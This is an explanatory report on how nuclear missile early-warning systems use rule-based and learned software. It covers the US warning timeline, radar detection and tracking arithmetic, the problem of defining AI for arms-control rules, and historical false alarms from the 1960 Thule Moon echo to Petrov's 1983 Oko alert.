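# Separating legacy automation from machine learning in nuclear early warning

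## How a missile warning is produced, and what counts as learned

Early warning systems are the sensors, computers and people that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. The first American radars built for early warning of missiles, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents. In the early 1970s, the United States added satellites that detect the heat of a launch.

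Computers in early-warning systems have detected and tracked objects automatically since the 1960s, following rules that engineers wrote. Software now in development does some of the same work but is trained on example data. Many governments and researchers want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) around nuclear weapons, and a limit that covers early warning must either distinguish the newer software from the older or apply to both. Whether the two can be distinguished depends on what the software does in the minutes between a launch and a president's decision.

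### One launch, minute by minute

A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed timeline of the American response to such a launch. The timeline is Blair's own reconstruction and not an official document, so the times are approximate.

About one minute after launch, a satellite registers the infrared glow of the missile's exhaust. The computer first outputs a detection, which declares that a hot spot comes from a real event and not from noise such as aurora, solar glare or interference. These examples of noise come from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in charge of American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) summarises and quotes the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, though a newer one may have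 replaced it since. Under the 2011 text, the balance between catching real events and issuing false reports is adjustable, but no setting eliminates false reports. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated a run of false alerts, had also written in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a sensor sensitive enough to miss no launch also picks up a good deal that is not a launch.

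When Iran fired missiles at American forces in January 2020, satellite sensors picked up an infrared flare, much as they would for a space launch. The satellite crew in Colorado had no siren or flashing red light, as C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) reported. The operator then has to judge whether the event on the screen is real or a system error, which Buckley Space Force Base, where the crew works, describes as an ordinary part of the job.

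Within seconds, software joins successive detections into one path, and two satellites that view the exhaust from different angles can fix that path in three dimensions. The resulting track gives a launch point, a heading, a predicted impact area and a time to impact. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force account of one officer on a warning crew, describes tracks filling the screens, each of them a possible weapon in flight. Time's *What If Hawaii's False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* says the satellites identify the launch site, trajectory and potential target within seconds. Any target identified that early is provisional, because the motor burns for four to seven minutes and the predicted impact point keeps moving until the motor stops.

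Classification, which assigns the object to a type, runs alongside tracking. In 1980 the system compared each infrared signature with those from earlier Soviet launches, according to Hart and Goldwater. By 2020 the crew in Colorado could tell from the flare which class of missile Iran had fired. STRATCOM's instruction divides this work differently. Its "detection" step includes telling a missile apart from known satellites, and its next step, "discrimination", uses features such as location and direction to separate events that threaten American interests from those that do not. A rule that named only "classification" would leave unclear which of these tasks it covered.

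At minute four, warning crews at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that validates warnings for North America, must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. By then, software has used all the tracks to produce a first attack characterisation, which estimates how many missiles are coming, where they were launched and what they are aimed at. If the crews report medium or high confidence, officers notify the President between minutes four and nine, and STRATCOM's commander has briefed him on the threat and his options by about minute ten. Ground radars pick up the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen. The crews then confirm the attack, while computers update the predicted impact areas. The President decides at about minute seventeen, and the first warheads land ten minutes later. On Blair's account, the President receives a spoken briefing that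 uses numbers produced by software.

Most of the human work consists of dismissing detections that are not threats. In 1980, officers at four command posts opened a "missile display conference" whenever the data were ambiguous. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the President. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on possible threats to North America. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference four times, and they had never convened a missile attack conference. Hayes notes that no comparable figures are public today, though a quiet shift at Buckley still involves between six and twenty missiles.

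The human check varies in strength. The satellites and ground stations used for nuclear warning also warn commanders in regions such as Korea and the Middle East, where missiles arrive so quickly that STRATCOM's instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a warning message, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. Because nuclear and regional warning share so much equipment, a rule on nuclear warning software would also affect software that protects troops from conventional missiles.

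### Why two kinds of sensor

The American practice is to confirm a warning with two sensors that respond to different physical effects, which the military calls dual phenomenology. The satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, and the radar detects radio waves that bounce off a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a motor to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo from an object on a ballistic path. A dead satellite does return a radar echo, but it has no hot exhaust for the infrared sensor to detect.

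Suppose, to illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, that the satellites gave a false indication in one hour out of a thousand and the radars did the same. If their errors were independent, both would err in the same hour about once in a million hours. Two satellites that face the same glare are not independent, so a second satellite is a weaker check than a radar. Different sensors are not independent either if their data pass through one faulty computer. The 1980 arrangement partly guarded against faulty computers. Satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data straight to all four command posts, and NORAD also sent its own analysis, so duty officers could compare two separate computations for missiles launched from submarines.

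Sources differ on when the second sensor becomes involved. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that software generates an alert automatically once the data pass preset thresholds, and that in the United States this happens only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That seems to conflict with Blair's timeline, in which crews report their confidence at minute four and the radars detect nothing before minute ten. The older evidence supports Blair. In Hart and Goldwater's description, the satellites alone trigger the process, and radar follows as a cross-check. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive from Space Operations Command, states that the infrared satellites cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning, and that satellites and radars contribute separately to confirming an attack.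 The two-sensor requirement probably governs confirmation and not the first alarm. If so, the President may be told of an intercontinental missile attack, and hear his options, while the only evidence is infrared data processed by software. A missile from a submarine close to the coast is a different case, since radar could detect it within minutes of launch.

### Rule-based processing and learned models

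Software handles most of the processing up to minute four, and it can be built in two ways. In the first, rule-based processing, people specify the steps and the decision thresholds. For example, they might program the software to report a possible launch whenever a hot spot stays brighter than a set level for ten seconds. An engineer who knows how rocket exhaust behaves chose both the level and the duration, and can explain them.

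A learned model gets its decision parameters from a training procedure. Engineers might collect ten thousand infrared recordings and label each one as a launch, a forest fire or a sunlit cloud. The procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the labels as often as possible. Afterwards the model applies those parameters to new recordings, a step called inference. Nobody chose the parameters, and in a large neural network, which may contain millions of them, nobody can say what most of them individually do.

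Whether a program counts as learned depends on where its numbers came from, which may not be clear from the finished code. A training procedure could also have produced the brightness level and the ten seconds in the first example, and the resulting program would be identical to that one, line for line. An inspector could usually recognize a neural network as learned from its code alone, but might also need the development records to classify a small model.

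The signature matching used in 1980 falls near the boundary between rule-based and learned methods. Its reference signatures were data from recorded launches. But storing examples for comparison differs from fitting parameters to them, so if people decided how close a match had to be, the method was rule-based.

Rule-based software and learned models can both be predictable, so predictability does not separate them, although people often use it that way. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls a system deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and gives rule-based systems as an example. A learned model whose parameters no longer change will normally pass that test too, but it lacks a set of reasons that a person wrote down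 in advance.

Models also differ in whether their parameters keep changing in service. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had when training ended, so the version on duty is the one engineers tested. Other models keep adjusting their parameters, so a test result applies only to the model as it was when tested. This is a bigger problem than usual in missile warning, because the data that arrive in service come from test flights, space launches, regional wars and false indications, and so far never from a nuclear attack on the United States. A model that kept learning from these data could drift towards treating everything as harmless. Ordinary tracking software also updates as it runs, but it revises its estimate of one missile's path with each detection, while the formula stays the same. A frozen model that engineers retrain and replace every few weeks is harder to classify, because each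 version can be tested, but only if somebody repeats the tests each time.

### Two meanings of "AI"

Experts on nuclear weapons do not agree on which of this software to call AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2024), treats AI as an umbrella term with two main branches, rule-based AI and machine learning. By that definition, early warning has relied on AI since the Cold War, and SIPRI describes missile warning systems as using "rule-based AI" to identify launches and trajectories before human operators validate the result. Mishra and Reiner appear to agree, but they repeat SIPRI's sentence word for word and cite it, so their workshop primer is not independent support. They also put the sentence under the heading "Traditional Machine Learning", which they define as algorithms that learn from data. Read literally, that would classify hand-written warning software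 as machine learning. The mistake does little harm in a primer, but in a treaty it could determine which radars are legal.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) use the narrower definition of AI in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Within NC3, they reserve the term for systems trained on large datasets and expressly exclude pre-programmed rules. They add that such systems give "predictive or generative outputs", but a hand-written tracker also predicts, so only the training requirement separates the two. Requiring a "large" dataset also leaves out some learned systems, such as a model fitted to a few hundred recorded launches.

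The broad usage makes sense because a false alarm is equally dangerous whether a person or an algorithm set the threshold. The narrow usage is also reasonable, because learned systems have hazards that hand-written rules do not share, at least not in the same form. Mennesson and Harjani point to the scarcity of realistic training data and the risk that an adversary tampers with that data so that a model ignores certain threats.

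Both definitions cause problems as the basis for a rule. Under SIPRI's definition, a ban on AI in early warning would cover every warning system in service, so a state that accepted it would have to switch off its radars or negotiate an exemption. Under the RSIS definition, the same ban would exclude all hand-written software, including a new program that sent alerts to a president without going through an officer. A pledge that covered only the launch decision would not need a definition of AI, but it would not restrict either hand-written or learned warning software. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions on the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. That decision comes at about minute seventeen in Blair's timeline, and a president who makes it freely but based on a false warning has still kept to the agreement.

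## Radar warning since 1960: thresholds, tracks and the North American false alarms

The first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. On 5 October, the Moon caused the station to report a missile threat, a serious false alarm that involved no learned model.

### What BMEWS did automatically

The US Air Force asked for missile-warning radars in 1955 but shelved the plan because it would cost about $1.3 billion. It revived the plan within weeks of the launch of the first Soviet satellite in October 1957, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history written for the Air Defense Command. A second station opened at Clear in Alaska in 1961 and a third at Fylingdales in England in 1963. A 1972 treaty later limited where the United States and the Soviet Union could build such radars.

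Thule had four fixed reflectors, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, which together covered an arc of 160 degrees. Each sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could work out the missile's path and impact area from its distance, direction and speed at these crossings. The 1955 plan had called for an impact forecast accurate to within 300 miles.

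The design also included a tracking radar, a steerable dish that would follow one object at a time and so reduce false alarms. Money was short, and Thule opened without one. Builders began work on its only tracker in October 1960, the month of the Moon alarm, and finished it the following July.

*BMEWS* (McManus 1996), a memoir by a technician who served at Thule, describes two IBM mainframes that took in the radar data and calculated whether each object could threaten North America. The results went to NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs, where a display showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact and the condition of each station. Ray notes that the process was normally automatic, with a manual method in reserve.

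Computers calculated the warnings from the start, but reporting them became automatic in stages. NORAD's historical summary for early 1961 dates fully automatic operation at Thule to 31 January. When Clear opened, its crew read each warning off the computer and passed it on by voice or teletype, and staff in Colorado entered it into the display by hand. A rule that exempted "existing automation" would have covered different functions at Clear in July 1961 than six months later.

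BMEWS could supply only a rough count of warheads, with approximate impact times and areas, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once top-secret study for the Pentagon. In exercises, national leaders had to decide on retaliation knowing little more than that. The warning was more useful to the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), half of which stood ready in the early 1960s to take off within fifteen minutes. SAC could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning because, unlike missiles, they could be called back. Its officers therefore had good reason to react early to a report that might be false.

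### Setting a threshold

Two methods are now standard in textbooks on radar processing, one for detection and one for tracking. The first BMEWS computers probably used simpler versions, because the usual analysis of the detection method dates from 1968 and the mathematician Rudolf Kalman published his tracking filter only in 1960.

A radar divides the space it searches into cells, each covering a small range of distances and directions, and measures the power received for each. It measures some power in every cell, because receivers generate noise and because rain, aurora and the ground reflect signals. The software therefore needs a threshold above which it declares a detection. A fixed threshold works badly, since one that suits a quiet night would produce thousands of false detections during an aurora.

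The usual solution is cell-averaging constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection. To test one cell, the software averages the power in N neighbouring cells and multiplies that average by a factor a. If the power in the cell under test exceeds the product, the software declares a detection. The engineer first chooses P, the acceptable probability that noise alone will cross the threshold. Suppose that the noise power in every cell is independent and follows an exponential distribution with the same mean, which is the standard model of receiver noise. Then P = (1 + a/N)^(−N), and solving for a gives:

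a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

With sixteen neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, P^(−1/N) is about 2.371, so a is 16 × 1.371, or about 21.9. If the engineer knew the true noise level, a factor of 13.8 would be enough. The higher factor allows for the chance that the sixteen neighbours are unusually quiet.

If the neighbouring cells average 2 units of power, the threshold is about 44 units. If an aurora raises their average to 10, the threshold rises to about 219 without human intervention. People chose N, P and the formula, but the incoming data determine the threshold for each cell. This is still rule-based processing, but it adapts to data, so a definition of AI that relied on adaptation alone would include it.

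A radar that tests ten million cells a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each test, would produce ten false detections every second. Engineers therefore require several threshold crossings before the software reports an object. If noise is independent from one look to the next, the probability of three false crossings in a row in the same cell is one in a billion billion, or about one false report every three thousand years at that rate of testing. A missile moves between looks, so a practical rule must also accept crossings in adjacent cells. If each later look could match any of nine cells, the interval would fall to about forty years, which is still tolerable.

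The calculation covers only independent noise. A satellite, a rocket body or the Moon returns a real echo on every look, so the test for repeated crossings makes the report look more reliable. Software can remove such false alarms only by identifying the object or excluding it in advance.

CFAR can also miss real missiles. If two missiles with equally strong echoes fly close enough together, each is among the other's sixteen neighbours and raises the average against which the software tests the other. The threshold is then at least 21.9/16, or 1.37, times the strength of either echo, so the software detects neither, however strong they are. Engineers know this problem and can, for example, discard the strongest neighbours before averaging. Even so, a short formula that people wrote and fully understood can make a warning radar miss missiles fired together, which it is built to detect.

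### Turning detections into a path

Tracking software most often uses some version of the Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be at each radar look, compares the prediction with the new detection, and estimates a position between the two. It gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

One step in a single dimension shows the arithmetic. The figures are invented.

- **Predict.** The software estimates that a missile is 2,000 km away and approaching at 5 km a second. Ten seconds later it should be 1,950 km away. The variance of the earlier estimate, which is the square of its typical error, was 9. Uncertainty about the speed adds 7, so the prediction has a variance of 16, or a typical error of 4 km.
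- **Compare.** The radar detects something at 1,956 km, which is 6 km farther than predicted. Radar measurements have a variance of 9, or a typical error of 3 km.
- **Correct.** The weight on the new measurement is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. The software moves its estimate by 0.64 × 6 km, to about 1,953.8 km. The new variance is 0.36 × 16, or 5.76, for a typical error of 2.4 km.

The corrected position is more reliable than either the prediction or the measurement. A full filter corrects the position in three dimensions and also revises the speed, since a missile that is farther away than expected is probably approaching more slowly. A radar that measures only positions can therefore obtain a speed. The software makes an inference, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it does this, and another when it extends the path to a point of impact.

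The software uses the same comparison to decide which detections belong to which object. If the combined typical error is 5 km, a detection 6 km from the predicted position is consistent with the track, but one 40 km away is off by eight times that error, and the software would treat it as noise or start a second track. People specify the error sizes, the cut-off and the equations of motion. The filter works well when objects move as those equations assume, but another kind of object can produce a meaningless track or none at all.

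### The Moon over Thule

Engineers had known that radar could reach the Moon since 1946, when the US Army bounced a signal off it, according to an IEEE article. In November 1957, the Air Force required that BMEWS reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. But the designers made no provision for the Moon, which rose into one of Thule's beams on 5 October 1960.

The radar echo from the Moon, 240,000 miles away, took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Science*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had led the building of the system. A pulse radar works out distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo, and a simple one assumes that every echo belongs to the latest pulse. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) gave the Thule radars a range of up to 3,000 nautical miles, from which an echo returns in 0.037 seconds. If the radar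 sent a new pulse at that interval, it would have sent almost seventy more before the Moon's echo arrived. Timed from the last of them, the echo would have seemed to come from within 3,000 nautical miles. This pulse rate is an assumption, but Time confirms that the echoes looked on the screens just like those from much nearer missiles.

NORAD's operations centre received an alarm at level five, then the highest level. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray gives the alarm level but no percentage, so the figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. If the system did produce it, the figure can only have measured how well the radar returns matched conditions set by engineers. It could not have been the probability of an attack, because the calculation left out at least one other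 possible source of strong echoes.

The evidence that led people to reject the alarm is clearer. Ray reports that the computer predicted no impact points and that NORAD therefore treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues agree, and add that SAC did the same. Ray's account also suggests why there was no prediction. The Moon crossed the lower fan, but the station did not report a crossing of the upper one until twenty minutes later. At 2,000 km the two fans are about 120 km apart in height, and a missile climbing at 3 km a second would cover that in forty seconds. No ballistic path to North America fits a twenty-minute gap.

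A second reason appears only in press accounts. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reported that Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. An officer told him that Khrushchev was in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem inconceivable. If the story is true, Slemon used information that radar could not provide.

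Accounts of the alarm's scale conflict too much for any of the numbers to be safe to use. A press clipping from about a year later, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a single missile. Time's *Television Actuals*, about a televised re-creation, reports more than a hundred objects, and McManus describes thousands of warnings. McManus also places NORAD's staff inside a locked Cheyenne Mountain, although in 1960 they worked in a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. His description of the equipment deserves more trust than his account of that night. He recalls that the angles and speeds of the echoes did not fit the computers' model of a real threat, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system. If he is right, the software had a suitable test for real threats but still raised the alarm.

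Once engineers knew the cause, they kept echoes from the Moon out of the computer, a repair Ray calls permanent. McManus describes a "Moon Gater" that shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so that an echo more than two seconds old arrived after the receiver had changed frequency. Operators switched it on whenever they expected the Moon to rise in a station's sector. The device left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control room routinely turned yellow.

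A learned model trained on recordings without a moonrise could have made the same mistake, and investigators could have identified the Moon as the cause just as easily by checking the sky. To fix the error, the engineers at Thule could state the missing condition, add it, and say what else it would affect, whereas the developers of a large neural network would have to add moonrises to the training data or put a hand-written filter in front of the model. If they retrained it, they would also have to test whether it responded differently to missiles.

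Other causes of false alarms emerged after one was fixed. Vehicles driving near Thule's reflectors and test equipment inside the station produced false reports until staff fitted the vehicles with suppressors and confined the equipment to shielded rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both radar fans. Engineers installed a modification in July 1961 that Ray credits with ending those alarms.

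That solution did not cover every radar or every object. On 3 October 1979, a different warning radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, mistook space debris for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. This time the software produced an impact prediction, so officers who reasoned, as in 1960, that a false alarm comes without impact points would have concluded that the missile was real.

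### Two alarms that no sensor caused

Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences, one of which the Mount Hebo report led to. Another, the only one that concerned real missiles, followed Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The other two followed alarms that began inside NORAD's computers, whereas in the Moon alarm and the Soviet alarm of 1983, a sensor responded to something real.

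On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers indicated a mass raid because someone had inadvertently fed simulated attack data into the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* connects this alarm with a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to telephone the President when he learned the warning was false. Simulated data are meant to resemble an attack, so the displays presumably made sense to the people watching them. The processing software may have worked perfectly, reporting an attack because its input described one.

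The alarm of 3 June 1980 made much less sense. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, the display at SAC's command post in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command post received indications of submarine-launched missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the displays jumped from two missiles to none and then to 200.

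Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. All the indications came over the circuit from NORAD, while the displays fed directly by the sensors stayed empty. Officers could not have checked a BMEWS report against a direct feed, because in 1980 BMEWS data still reached the other command posts only through NORAD. Wainstein and colleagues record that in 1960 the Air Force rejected plans to send those data straight to SAC.

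People still reacted to the alarm after they had stopped believing it. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off under the standing procedure for such a conference. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

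NORAD ran its computers again in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines a second time, because NORAD was running the test on the system that served the other command posts. NORAD had no separate test facility until late September. The 1979 alarm had also come from mixing tests with live operation. Testing had contributed to two false alarms in seven months, so a rule requiring more frequent tests of warning software would have to specify where they take place.

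Investigators traced the June errors to one integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the machine that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by continuously sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of those zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the mistake. Congress's audit office (GAO, 1985) put the chip's price at 46 cents and also blamed lax test procedures. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million.

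The explanation of the chip failure was incomplete. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and Hart and Goldwater list the chip as the source without explaining why it failed only intermittently. NORAD's spokesmen also told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, and that nobody had recorded such incidents before June 1980. Errors in hand-built systems were traceable when an alarm was serious enough for someone to investigate and the equipment allowed the error to be reproduced. A bad chip would be just as easy to trace under a learned model. Written rules make tracing easier when the error is in the decision logic itself, as it was in the Moon false alarm.

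Hart and Goldwater insisted that the incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data at every step and only they could order a response. GAO thought that American forces had come uncomfortably close to reacting prematurely. The two judgements are compatible, because bombers can start their engines, or even take off, long before anyone orders an attack. However, there was an air of confusion after the officers had dismissed the data, and the senators doubted whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray indications.

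The Department of Defense told the President in *False Alerts* (1980) that, after the second alert, the command responsible for warning stopped using the affected computer system as its main source of warning data for the other command posts. Engineers then added error-checking codes to the messages, gave the line checks a format that contained no missile counts, and installed a display of outgoing messages at NORAD. None of the repairs that Hart and Goldwater list changed how software detected or tracked missiles, so a rule that covered only that software would not have required any of them. One of the changes was to the instructions for SAC's duty officer, who had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, whatever its source. Under the new instructions, he would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with data that came directly from the sensors.

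## The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. There were no missiles, and a satellite had probably picked up sunlight, much as the radar at Thule had picked up the Moon. The computer classified the signal as a launch and rated the reliability of the report as "highest".

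### Looking along the edge of the Earth

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), each satellite carried an infrared sensor behind a telescope mirror about 50 cm across. The satellite sent its images directly to a ground station about 70 km south-west of Moscow, where computers processed them.

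Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that rose to about 39,700 km and took just under twelve hours. Near the top of that orbit, high over northern Europe, it viewed the American missile fields close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so a climbing missile soon stood out against black space. Each satellite could watch the fields this way for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The full design had nine, partly to reduce the chance that the Sun would blind every satellite watching the fields at once.

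The main advantage of the edge-on view was that it reduced false alarms from sunlight (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Rocket exhaust consists mostly of water vapour and carbon dioxide and glows most strongly at a few infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected off low clouds near the rim must take a long path through this air, so little of it reaches the satellite. The air also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km or 30 to 40 km, depending on the sensor's wavelength. The designers thus gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms, a choice they made in the optics before any software ran.

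Podvig accepts the common Western explanation that the edge-on view was due to poor Soviet sensors, but gives several other reasons. The system had to detect only land-based missiles launched from American territory. A satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, could not have looked down on the United States while remaining in sight of a Soviet ground station. Early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years, and replacing them in geostationary orbit would have cost more.

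Forden and colleagues offer what they call a guess about how sunlight still got through. Scattered high clouds may have lain over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, above most of the absorbing air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the Sun could line up with the missile field and the satellite so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Different clouds catching the light in turn would explain why the computer reported one launch after another.

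The geostationary satellite that the Soviet Union added in 1984 is weak evidence that reflections caused the 1983 alarm, although some accounts cite it as support. The satellite watched the same missile fields from another direction, which does protect against reflections. But Podvig records that the Soviet Union had registered its orbital position in 1981 and planned to use it from 1982.

### What the screen showed

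Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He therefore probably understood the software's weaknesses better than most duty officers would have.

Stanislav Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, and three more followed. The computer then changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". The first message was a classification, while the second was a crude attack characterisation because it combined several launches into one attack.

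Petrov could look for confirmation from people who watched the satellite's images. Each satellite had smaller telescopes that gave a wide view in infrared and visible light, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel for the operators. The BBC calls the people who told Petrov they had seen no missiles "satellite radar operators", but they were more likely watching this channel. Their view came from the same satellite, and the same sunlight could affect it, so it was not an independent source of evidence. But it bypassed the software that had classified the signal, so it was a useful check on that software.

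Ground radar could not help in the first minutes, because the Soviet radars gave at most about fifteen minutes' warning, roughly half a missile's flight time. Physics Today mentions that radar showed nothing out of the ordinary, but this early in the flight it would have shown nothing during a real attack either. Petrov told the news agency TASS that he reported a false alarm after two minutes, according to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian think tank PIR Center. If he remembered the time correctly, the empty radar screens could not have justified his decision.

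The two sensors' roles were reversed in January 1995, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American Trident missile. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected such a signature. The Oko satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches, which probably helped Russian leaders conclude that no large attack was under way.

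### What Petrov reported, and why

Accounts conflict on whether Petrov reported anything. According to the opening of the BBC article, he decided not to tell his superiors, but according to a later passage, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In the Arms Control Association's account, he refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

Podvig returned to the question in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022), a post on his website. He writes that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, especially if it had counted more than one launch, and that Petrov then called to insist it was false. Forden and colleagues had also thought automatic forwarding possible, because in Petrov's later account the General Staff seemed to be calling him for information. In this version, Petrov withheld his confirmation but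 could not stop the alarm from being sent, which explains most of the conflict between the accounts.

Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement:

- **The number of missiles.** He expected an American attack to be massive, and Forden and colleagues report his conclusion that nobody starts a war with five missiles.
- **The strength of the alert.** He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under those circumstances.
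- **The visual operators.** They had seen nothing, though the PIR Center article points out that in some interviews Petrov said he was forbidden to use their information, and in others that it helped him decide.
- **Instinct.** He told RFE/RL that he had a funny feeling in his gut.

The first reason drew on knowledge of American strategy, which an infrared sensor could not supply. It was a good argument but not conclusive. In 1995 a single missile was worrying because it might have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Petrov never claimed to be certain. In an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

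### How much depended on him

Podvig doubts that Petrov's report alone prevented a war. At least three command centres stood between the satellite operators and a decision, and the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces post treats it as certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if none had, Podvig argues, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate, and the forces would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

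Wright (2015), in *Stanislav Petrov And The Day the World Almost Ended (Really)*, takes the opposite view, that the Soviet Union kept its missiles ready to launch before American warheads landed. Podvig (1994) was once closer to this view. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, he called the ability to launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence policies. His later argument is more specific because he describes the Soviet procedure and explains that the country's geography left too little time to launch on warning.

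Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, told the PIR Center author that the Oko satellites were still in pilot operation at the time and not yet part of the control loop. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig, who writes that Oko formally entered combat service in 1982.

The political climate could have made an error harder to catch, because people who expect an attack are more likely to believe an alarm. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that senior Soviet officials, to varying degrees, feared a Western first strike in 1983. Petrov knew the software, and his call gave them an early reason to doubt the alarm, but nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

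### A machine's verdict in 1983

The Soviet Union never published Oko's algorithm, and very little is known about it. Podvig reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections of the Sun. RFE/RL adds that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Public accounts do not explain what the 28 or 29 checks measured or how the computer assigned the rating "highest". The rating may have been a calculated probability, or it may only have meant that the signal had passed every check.

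The software is generally described as rule-based, and probably was, given its date and its series of checks, but engineers may have taken some of its thresholds from data. Before 1981 the Oko satellites could not see the operational missile bases from their orbits, and Podvig thinks they were most likely observing test launches from Vandenberg in California. Engineers could have used recordings of those launches to adjust thresholds by hand or with a fitting procedure. A state that wanted an exemption for rule-based software would have to release development records to show which method its engineers had used.

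Limited experience is a problem for legacy automation as well as for learned models. When the alarm occurred, the satellites had been observing the operational missile fields for about two and a half years, a period that included only two earlier autumn equinoxes.

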